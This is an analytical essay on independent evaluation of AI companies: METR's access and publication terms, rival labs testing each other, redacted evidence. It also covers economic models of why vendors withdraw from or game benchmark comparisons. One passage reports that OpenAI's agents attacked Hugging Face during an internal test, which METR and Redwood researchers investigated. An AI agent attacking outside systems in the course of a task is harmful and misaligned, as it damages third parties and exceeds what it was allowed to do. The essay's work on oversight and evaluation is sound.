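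METR showed its account of the incidents to several AI companies before publication and made minor wording changes after hearing from them. The companies had a legitimate interest because the data was partly theirs.

### How the terms have changed

METR used to warn people not to overstate its work with companies. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* explained that METR had not "audited" OpenAI's GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, and described that early work as informal pilots or research collaborations, all under non-disclosure agreements. METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell outsiders what it found, nobody formally expected the findings to affect a release, and METR lacked the access needed for a proper evaluation.

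The terms improved in steps. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) for June to August states that OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" when METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, and that the answers made METR more confident that its measurements were not misleading. After the four-company pilot, Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team was getting "employee-like access" and would publish the results of its risk assessments. Akinai (2026) writes in a Japanese news report that the team has six people, company hardware and office space, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of the risk analysis.

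| Arrangement | What METR could see | What METR could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Early work on GPT-4 and Claude | Less than a proper evaluation requires | Nothing without the company's consent |
| GPT-5, 2025 | The model's reasoning and OpenAI's answers to the checklist | Its evaluation of the model |
| Four-company pilot, 2026 | Internal models and non-public information | One joint report, with company approval for non-public evidence |
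| Anthropic, from October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see | Its risk assessments, though Anthropic can redact evidence |

Working inside a company may also be more secure. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the research organisation GovAI, argues that such arrangements give evaluators deeper access under stronger security controls. Material that stays on Anthropic's computers can't leak from METR's. But an evaluator that uses the company's hardware and offices depends on the company even for its daily work.

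### Rivals testing each other

In mid-2025 OpenAI and Anthropic, with no neutral evaluator, each ran its own safety tests on models the other had already released. Both published their findings in August. Engineers at a rival company have the skill to find faults and a commercial reason to look for them. But the two companies used different tests, so readers could not compare the results directly. Each company also knew that the other was writing about its models, which could encourage both to be lenient. MLPerf limits the same risk by letting every vendor in a round check the code.

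The exercise also gave each company much less access than METR later got, since it did not cover either company's unreleased models or internal records. Social and legal obstacles make it very hard for companies to share detailed information privately with competitors, according to *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026), which Ajeya Cotra of METR wrote in a personal capacity. She also reports that an attempt to share evidence between labs proved very difficult.

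Elon Musk suggested in September 2026 that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that some people think this is unlikely because the leading companies compete so fiercely.

### What the companies propose

AI companies have also proposed how outsiders should assess them. The Frontier Model Forum says an outside assessor can check a company's own tests, examine its safety claims with different methods, or supply expertise and staff that it lacks. In each case, developers engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals". This is reasonable engineering advice, but it lets the company decide when an assessor arrives and how much the assessor sees. GovAI would leave companies less choice, with continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear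 procedure for escalating concerns.

OpenAI proposed in September 2026 that companies publicly report incidents in which their models misbehave, and bring in outside auditors for the more complex cases. Curi notes that this too would be voluntary.

In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged on 12 September. OpenAI says the agreements meet its commitments under a White House accord, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. Altman's pledge went further than the accord, so the agreements could satisfy the accord without fulfilling the pledge. If OpenAI does less than Altman promised, METR can complain or withdraw,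 but it has no obvious way to make OpenAI keep the promise.

### Can an evaluator be independent if it needs an invitation?

Critics argue that voluntary access leaves companies in charge of their own scrutiny. Tech Policy Press writes that developers largely decide what information reaches outside researchers. Henry Papadatos, who runs the non-profit SaferAI, told Curi that the companies' efforts are good but rest only on goodwill, which is not enough.

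METR does not depend on the companies for money. It takes no funding from AI companies or donations from employees of the frontier ones, and METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026. But it accepts large amounts of free model use, and only the companies can give it access to their unreleased models. Personal ties are also a concern in such a small field. Curi reports that a lead outside investigator of a security incident at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, who joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. METR says he joined after the investigation ended.

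That investigation is also a good argument for voluntary access. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an internal test. Platformer reports that OpenAI did not have to open its records, but let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, another AI research group, examine the incident for six days. They published 91 pages about it.

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that Anthropic's central estimate there was just under two, and that the company thought the speedup might plausibly have exceeded two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would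 have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its estimate, but someone with only the public version could not have known how close the estimate was to two or how unsure the company was.

The same case supports the critics. METR's separate assessment of Anthropic's progress, published in November, disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. That is a serious reason, since faster progress elsewhere might add to the risk METR studies. But the redactions left readers little means of checking METR's conclusion. Cotra had argued in September that evaluators should publish as much of their evidence as possible, partly so that outsiders can tell a rigorous evaluator from one a company chose for being friendly. She accepted that some redaction is unavoidable.

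Voluntary access also concentrates criticism on the companies that allow the most access. METR's updates page lists eight reviews in 2026 that each cover one company's models, monitoring or risk reports. Six are about Anthropic, two are about OpenAI, and none are about Google or Meta. METR may have had less opportunity or time to examine Google and Meta, so having fewer published criticisms doesn't show that they have fewer problems.

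On balance, METR's work is worth having because its access produced evidence that the public would otherwise lack, though the redactions are a reason to trust some conclusions less. The more serious weakness is that METR cannot do comparable work at a company that refuses. A bipartisan group of six members of the US House of Representatives has proposed a law that would partly change this, according to Rep. Ted Lieu's official website. Developers of the most powerful models would have to submit them for independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Department of Commerce, but they might still be free to refuse the wider kind of assessment that METR carried out.

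## Why vendors refuse, leave or game a comparison

When a vendor refuses a test or withdraws from one, buyers have to guess how good its product is. Economists have studied these guesses since the early 1980s. In their models, a seller's chance of hiding a bad result depends mainly on whether buyers know the result exists.

### When buyers know there is a result

Suppose a seller offers a closed box that could hold zero to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet about it, but can't lie. Grossman (1981) argues in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* that the seller can't gain by keeping quiet. If the box held three apples, the seller could say "at least three" and charge more than for an unlabelled box, so a buyer who hears nothing concludes that the box is empty. Likewise, "at least six" must mean exactly six, because a seller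 with seven apples would have said "at least seven".

The same reasoning applies to test scores. Suppose buyers know that ten vendors took a test and that their scores were 10, 20 and so on up to 100, but each vendor decides whether to publish its own. If nobody published, buyers would value every product at the average, 55. The five vendors above 55 would therefore publish, and the average of the silent ones would fall to 30. The vendors with 40 and 50 would then publish too, followed by the one with 30 and the one with 20. Only the worst vendor would stay silent, so buyers could infer its score. Economists call this *unravelling*.

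Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result with a salesman who can hold back facts about a product but can't misstate them. His proof assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is holding something back. He suggested studying what happens when the buyer can't tell, but left that to others.

### When buyers don't know

Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers sometimes withhold facts, such as earnings forecasts, that would move the share price without affecting the firm's future earnings. As *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) summarises the model, a seller may have no evidence and cannot prove that it has none, so a seller with bad evidence can pretend to have none.

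Corvo's silent exit in the invented lease study works in the same way, because buyers can't tell Corvo from a company that never took part. This protects Corvo only partly, because a careful buyer knows that some of the missing vendors are hiding low scores and will think a little less of every missing vendor.

### How low a score has to be before a vendor leaves

A simple version of Dye's model shows how well a vendor can hide a low score by withdrawing silently. In the model, scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. A share p of all vendors enters the test, and the rest stay out for reasons unrelated to quality. Buyers value a listed vendor at its score and an unlisted vendor at the average for all unlisted vendors. After seeing its score, a vendor withdraws if buyers would value it more highly unlisted.

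Write scores as fractions of 100, and let t be the cut-off below which vendors leave. The unlisted vendors are then a mixture:

- a share 1 − p of all vendors never entered, and their average quality is 1/2;
- a share p·t entered and left, and their average score is t/2.

The average of the whole unlisted group is:

A = [(1 − p)/2 + p·t²/2] / [(1 − p) + p·t]

A vendor exactly at the cut-off gains nothing by leaving or staying, so t must equal A. Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2011), in *Not Only What But also When*, point out this equality in Dye's setting. Putting t in place of A and multiplying out gives:

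p·t² + 2(1 − p)·t − (1 − p) = 0

Now let s = √(1 − p), so that 1 − p is s² and p is 1 − s². The positive solution of the equation is:

t = (s − s²)/(1 − s²) = s/(1 + s)

On the original scale, vendors scoring below 100·s/(1 + s) leave. *Random Disclosure Costs* (Bertomeu, Cheynel and Hu, 2026) has a more general equation that gives the same cut-off when publishing costs the seller nothing.

Suppose three quarters of vendors enter, so p is 0.75 and s is 0.5. The cut-off is 33.3. A third of the entrants, or a quarter of all vendors, score below that and leave. The remaining scores run from 33.3 to 100 and average 66.7, although the true average is 50.

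The cut-off settles there because a lower or higher one would give some vendors a reason to switch. If only vendors below 20 left, the unlisted group would average 35, so a vendor with 30 would want to join it. If everyone below 50 left, the group would also average 35, and a vendor with 40 would rather be listed.

| Share of vendors that enter | Cut-off | Share of all vendors that leave silently | Published average |
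|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 46.4 | 11.6% | 73.2 |
| 50% | 41.4 | 20.7% | 70.7 |
| 75% | 33.3 | 25.0% | 66.7 |
| 90% | 24.0 | 21.6% | 62.0 |
| 99% | 9.1 | 9.0% | 54.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 0% | 50.0 |

No entry rate makes a larger share of vendors leave silently than the 75 percent in the example. When nearly every vendor enters, few stay out from the start, so an absent vendor is more likely to be suspected of withdrawing.

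The range from 0 to 100 is only a convenience. If lease products all scored between 50 and 90, the cut-off would be 63.3, a third of the way up that range, and Corvo, which scored 58, would leave.

Silent exit also harms vendors that never entered the test. In the example, buyers value both groups at 33.3, although the vendors that left average 16.7 and those that never entered would have averaged 50. The vendors that never entered lose as much as those that left gain, so Dunmore, which declined before any testing, has a good reason to want Corvo's exit on record.

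### What changes when exits are recorded

If the evaluator names every vendor that withdraws, buyers can tell the vendors that left from those that never entered. They value those that never entered at 50. The group that left unravels, as with the ten vendors above, because a vendor that scored 20 doesn't want buyers to mistake it for one that scored 5. The cut-off falls to zero, and in theory every entrant lets the evaluator publish its score.

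Buyers sometimes learn about an exit even if the evaluator doesn't record it, as they did when a reporter asked vLex about the Vals study. Dye finds in *Investor Sophistication and Voluntary Disclosures* that firms withhold less as investors become more likely to know whether a firm has information. In the example, if half the buyers know which vendors entered, and vendors care about their average standing among all buyers, the cut-off falls from 33.3 to 22.9. Good trade press coverage therefore partly makes up for an evaluator's failure to record exits.

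### Why recording exits can keep vendors away

So far we have treated the share of vendors that enter as fixed. But a vendor deciding whether to enter will consider what happens if it does badly.

A vendor that has no idea how it will score does better by entering if it can leave silently. It has a one-in-three chance of scoring below 33.3, and if it does, it leaves and buyers value it at 33.3. Otherwise it stays and scores 66.7 on average. Entering is therefore worth 55.6 points on average, compared with 33.3 for staying out. If exits are recorded, entering is worth 50 on average, the same as staying out, so even a small expense, such as a week of an engineer's time, or a dislike of risk would be enough to make the vendor refuse.

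To compare how well the two rules inform buyers, we can use the mean squared error, as *Coarse Grades* (Harbaugh and Rasmusen, 2018) does. This is the average squared gap between each product's quality and the buyers' estimate of it. With scores again written as fractions, the error is t²/3 for silent exit. For recorded exit it is (1 − p′)/12, if a share p′ of vendors enters and refusals are unrelated to quality.

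Buyers are equally well informed under recorded and silent exit when p′, the share of vendors that enter if exits are recorded, is 1 − 4t², where t is the cut-off. With a cut-off of one third, that share is 55.6 percent. If recording exits reduces entry from 75 percent to 65, buyers' typical error (the square root of the mean squared error) is 17.1 points, compared with 19.2 under silent exit. If entry falls to 50 percent, the typical error is 20.4 points, slightly worse than under silent exit. If 90 percent of vendors would enter under silent exit, the break-even entry rate is 76.9 percent.

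This comparison favors silent exit more than it may appear to, because it assumes that buyers understand what a missing vendor might mean. It is also biased against recorded exit in one respect, because it treats refusals as uninformative. If buyers know that a vendor could easily have entered, they may take its refusal as a sign that it expected a low score, which gives vendors that expect a good score a reason to enter.

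A vendor may already know its score, perhaps from thorough private testing. If exits are recorded, a vendor that expects 25 can refuse to take part, and buyers can't tell it from the companies that were too busy. In the example, everyone below 33.3 would refuse instead of leaving, and buyers would know no more than before. Recording exits therefore reveals only the bad results that surprise the vendor. The English eye-screening study offers evidence that vendors do refuse because they expect a poor score, since it listed low confidence in a product's performance among the reasons for early departures.

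*Fear of Rejection?* (Farhi, Lerner and Tirole, 2013) examines whether certifiers should reveal which applicants they turned down. In their model, sellers can apply to a demanding certifier first and, if rejected, to an easier one. They conclude that compulsory disclosure would help sellers as a group but leave buyers less informed about quality. A seller that fears a public rejection has more reason to go straight to the easier certifier, whose approval is weaker evidence of quality. An AI vendor could avoid a rigorous test that records withdrawals and choose an easier one.

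### Less detail can bring in more vendors

Evaluators can also make entry more attractive by publishing less detail. Harbaugh and Rasmusen assume that sellers know their own quality and that certification is a burden to them. If the time and trouble are equivalent to losing 20 points and the evaluator publishes exact scores, only vendors above 40 enter. A vendor with a score of 30 would net 10 by entering, but buyers would value it at 20 if it stayed out.

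The evaluator could instead publish exact scores above 40 and only the word "pass" for scores from 20 to 40. Buyers would then value a "pass" at 30 and a vendor that stays out at 10, because the vendors still outside all score below 20. A vendor with 25 ends up with 10 after the cost of entering, the same as if it had stayed out, so every vendor above 20 is willing to enter. Buyers lose some detail about the weaker entrants but can now tell them from the worst products, and buyers' typical error falls from 7.3 points to 3.7.

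The paper's data on environmental labels give some support to this theory. Of the 174 voluntary labels in OECD countries with grading data, only five gave exact grades or more than a few levels, while all five mandatory labels did. However, governments and voluntary schemes may differ in other ways, such as their budgets, which could also explain the gap.

This is a reason for an AI evaluator to publish a "pass" list below the top scores. The argument is less convincing when the weaker entrants differ in ways that matter to buyers. A hospital choosing between two products that both passed would still want to know which one misses more disease.

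### Buyers may not notice who is missing

All of this assumes that buyers draw the right conclusion from a vendor's absence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this in an experiment in which one player could choose whether to reveal private information to another. The informed players revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many of the other players were not suspicious enough about what they hadn't been told, at least without repeated feedback on their decisions.

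A law firm that buys research software every few years gets very little feedback of this kind. It has more money at stake than a participant in an experiment and can ask the vendor questions, so it may be more careful, but it first has to notice that a vendor is missing from the comparison.

On average, the players who withheld information predicted fairly accurately how others would respond, and they adjusted how much they withheld to match. If vendors judge their customers equally well, they will leave comparisons more often when customers pay less attention.

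Inattentive buyers can change the results a lot. If everyone values an unlisted vendor at 50, the cut-off rises from 33.3 to 50, and the published average is 75. If only half do and the rest reason carefully, the cut-off is about 42. Recording withdrawals helps, but if half the buyers never read the note about them and value the missing vendors at 50, the cut-off is 33.3 instead of zero. An evaluator that hides a withdrawal in a footnote therefore loses much of the benefit of recording it. It would do better to list the vendor in the main table, with "withdrew" in place of a score.

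### Who stays out, and why others leave

The vendors that never enter may also be better or worse than average. The cut-off in the example falls from 33.3 to about 22 if they would have averaged only 30, because buyers then think less of every missing vendor, and rises to about 43 if they would have averaged 70.

The second case could easily occur. Market leaders may stay out because they have the most to lose from a narrow defeat, as Artificial Lawyer suggested about the legal research study. If the leaders' products are good, buyers will think fairly well of missing vendors in general, and a small company with a poor score can withdraw without arousing much suspicion.

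Vendors also leave for reasons unrelated to their scores. A company may have been sold, or it may have discontinued the product after the evaluator tested it. Bertomeu and colleagues model such reasons as a cost of disclosure that varies from firm to firm and that only the firm knows. For some firms, the cost may be so high that they would never disclose.

Suppose exits are on record, but 10 percent of entrants have to leave for innocent reasons that buyers can't check. Buyers can't tell these vendors from those that leave because of a low score, just as they couldn't tell non-entrants from them before. The same formula applies, with s equal to √0.1, and vendors scoring below 24 leave. Nearly a third of all entrants withdraw, about two thirds of them to hide a low score.

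Even a modest cost of publishing, such as legal review, can lead some vendors to withdraw. If that cost is equivalent to 5 points and withdrawals are on record, vendors scoring below 10 leave. A vendor scoring exactly 10 would have 5 left after the cost, the same value buyers assign to a withdrawn vendor.

So a recorded exit doesn't prove failure. Bertomeu and colleagues also found that companies don't always suppress bad news. Managers' earnings forecasts contained many negative surprises, which the standard models with a fixed cost would rule out. Evaluators can help innocent vendors by checking the reason for an exit and publishing it. If the evaluator confirms that Corvo's product no longer exists, buyers don't need to guess, and vendors with low scores can't use the same excuse.

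### Picking which results to show

A vendor can also take part and still hide bad results from buyers, for example through best-of-N selection or by advertising only the tests it won. Milgrom analysed a version of this in which the salesman has many facts about a product, the buyer has time for only a few, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. A sensible buyer assumes that each remaining fact is no better than the worst one reported. If a vendor advertises its three best results out of ten comparable tests, buyers should assume the other seven are no better than the worst of those three, but they can do this only if they know there were ten tests.

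Sellers can also choose a test that suits them. In *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2018) study a seller that doesn't know its product's quality and can pay for a test before deciding whether to publish the result. They find that simple pass-or-fail tests are likely to dominate when sellers choose the test, and that a planner acting for society could improve the outcome by raising the standard for a pass. A "pass" from an evaluator that vendors chose may therefore mean less than one from an evaluator chosen by a large customer.

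Evaluators have commercial reasons to accommodate vendors. Farhi and colleagues give the example of the College Board, which runs the SAT, a US university entrance exam. In 2009 it began letting students choose which scores universities would see. The rival ACT exam had long allowed this, and Stanford's head of admissions asked whether the College Board was worried about losing market share. Farhi and colleagues also describe credit rating agencies that accepted a "break-up fee" from companies unhappy with a proposed rating, which the agency might then never publish. A neutral evaluator of AI products may not take fees from vendors, but it could still lose participants if it refuses to let them withdraw silently and a rival allows it.

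### Comparing the remedies

The table applies several remedies, one at a time, to the example in which 75 percent of vendors enter. Some figures depend on further assumptions explained below.

| Remedy | Vendors leave below | Effect on a vendor deciding whether to enter |
|---|---|---|
| None (silent exit) | 33.3 | It can enter and hide a bad score |
| Naming vendors that withdraw | 0 | Entry is riskier |
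| Publishing the list of invitees | 25.5 | Refusing looks worse |
| Counting exits without names | 33.3 | Almost none |
| Exit deadline before scores | No exits based on scores | Entry is riskier |
| One registered version per vendor | 33.3 | It can't pick the best of several scores |
| Delayed naming | 15.5 | A bad score does less harm |
| Purchase conditional on a published score | 17.8 | Refusing costs sales |

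**List of invitees.** The evaluator names every vendor it invited, as the English eye-screening researchers did. Suppose that of every 100 vendors, 75 enter, 10 refuse and 15 are never invited. Buyers can then disregard the 15, so a vendor that stayed out because of a low score is grouped with fewer vendors that were absent for other reasons. The list also pressures vendors to enter, because refusing an invitation now looks worse. This is hard on a company that was too busy to take part, and publishing each vendor's reply would be fairer.

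Publishing a count such as "25 of 75 vendors withdrew after seeing their scores" lets readers correct the published average without naming the vendors that left. If readers assume that the missing scores are spread evenly between zero and the lowest published score, 33.3, those scores average 16.7, and the average for all 75 entrants is 50, the true value. The count doesn't change the cut-off, because the careful buyers in the model already expect this many exits. Real buyers usually don't know how many to expect, so the count is more useful to them. The count does vendors almost no harm in a large market, but in a small one it may reveal who left.

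**Exit deadline.** A vendor may study the method and check that the evaluator has installed its product correctly, but it must decide whether to stay before it sees a score. Most good reasons for leaving will have come up by then. NIST uses a similar rule in its face recognition tests. Some vendors will still refuse to take part, because a vendor that is unsure of its score faces the same risk as it does when exits are on record. Those that leave before the deadline at least avoid the suspicion that they saw a bad result. The evaluator should still offer a retest if it later finds a serious fault in the set-up.

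Under a one-version rule, the vendor names the version it wants to enter before the test, and the evaluator publishes that version's score or none. This prevents best-of-N selection, where a vendor tests several versions and publishes only the best score. It doesn't stop a vendor from withdrawing its only product, so it needs to be combined with a rule on withdrawal. Vendors can still compare versions in private on their own questions, which is ordinary product development.

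Under **delayed naming**, the evaluator lists the participants immediately but reveals who earned which score later. Until then, buyers value every participant at the published average. If the evaluator matches scores to names halfway through the time a product is on sale, a vendor that scored 20 gets a much better valuation for half that time, so it will stay. Vendors can also use the delay to fix their products. The delay hurts buyers, because those who have to choose early can't tell a good product from a bad one, and the tested version may no longer be on sale when the scores are matched to names.

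**Purchase conditions.** Customers can refuse to buy from any vendor without a published score. The figure in the table assumes that half the market does so and the other half reasons as before. This condition is the most direct way to discourage refusal, since a vendor that stays out loses the same sales as one that leaves. It needs to require a published score rather than just entry, or a vendor could enter, withdraw and still qualify. Only large customers can insist on it, and it could shut out a small company that has a good product but can't afford to take part.
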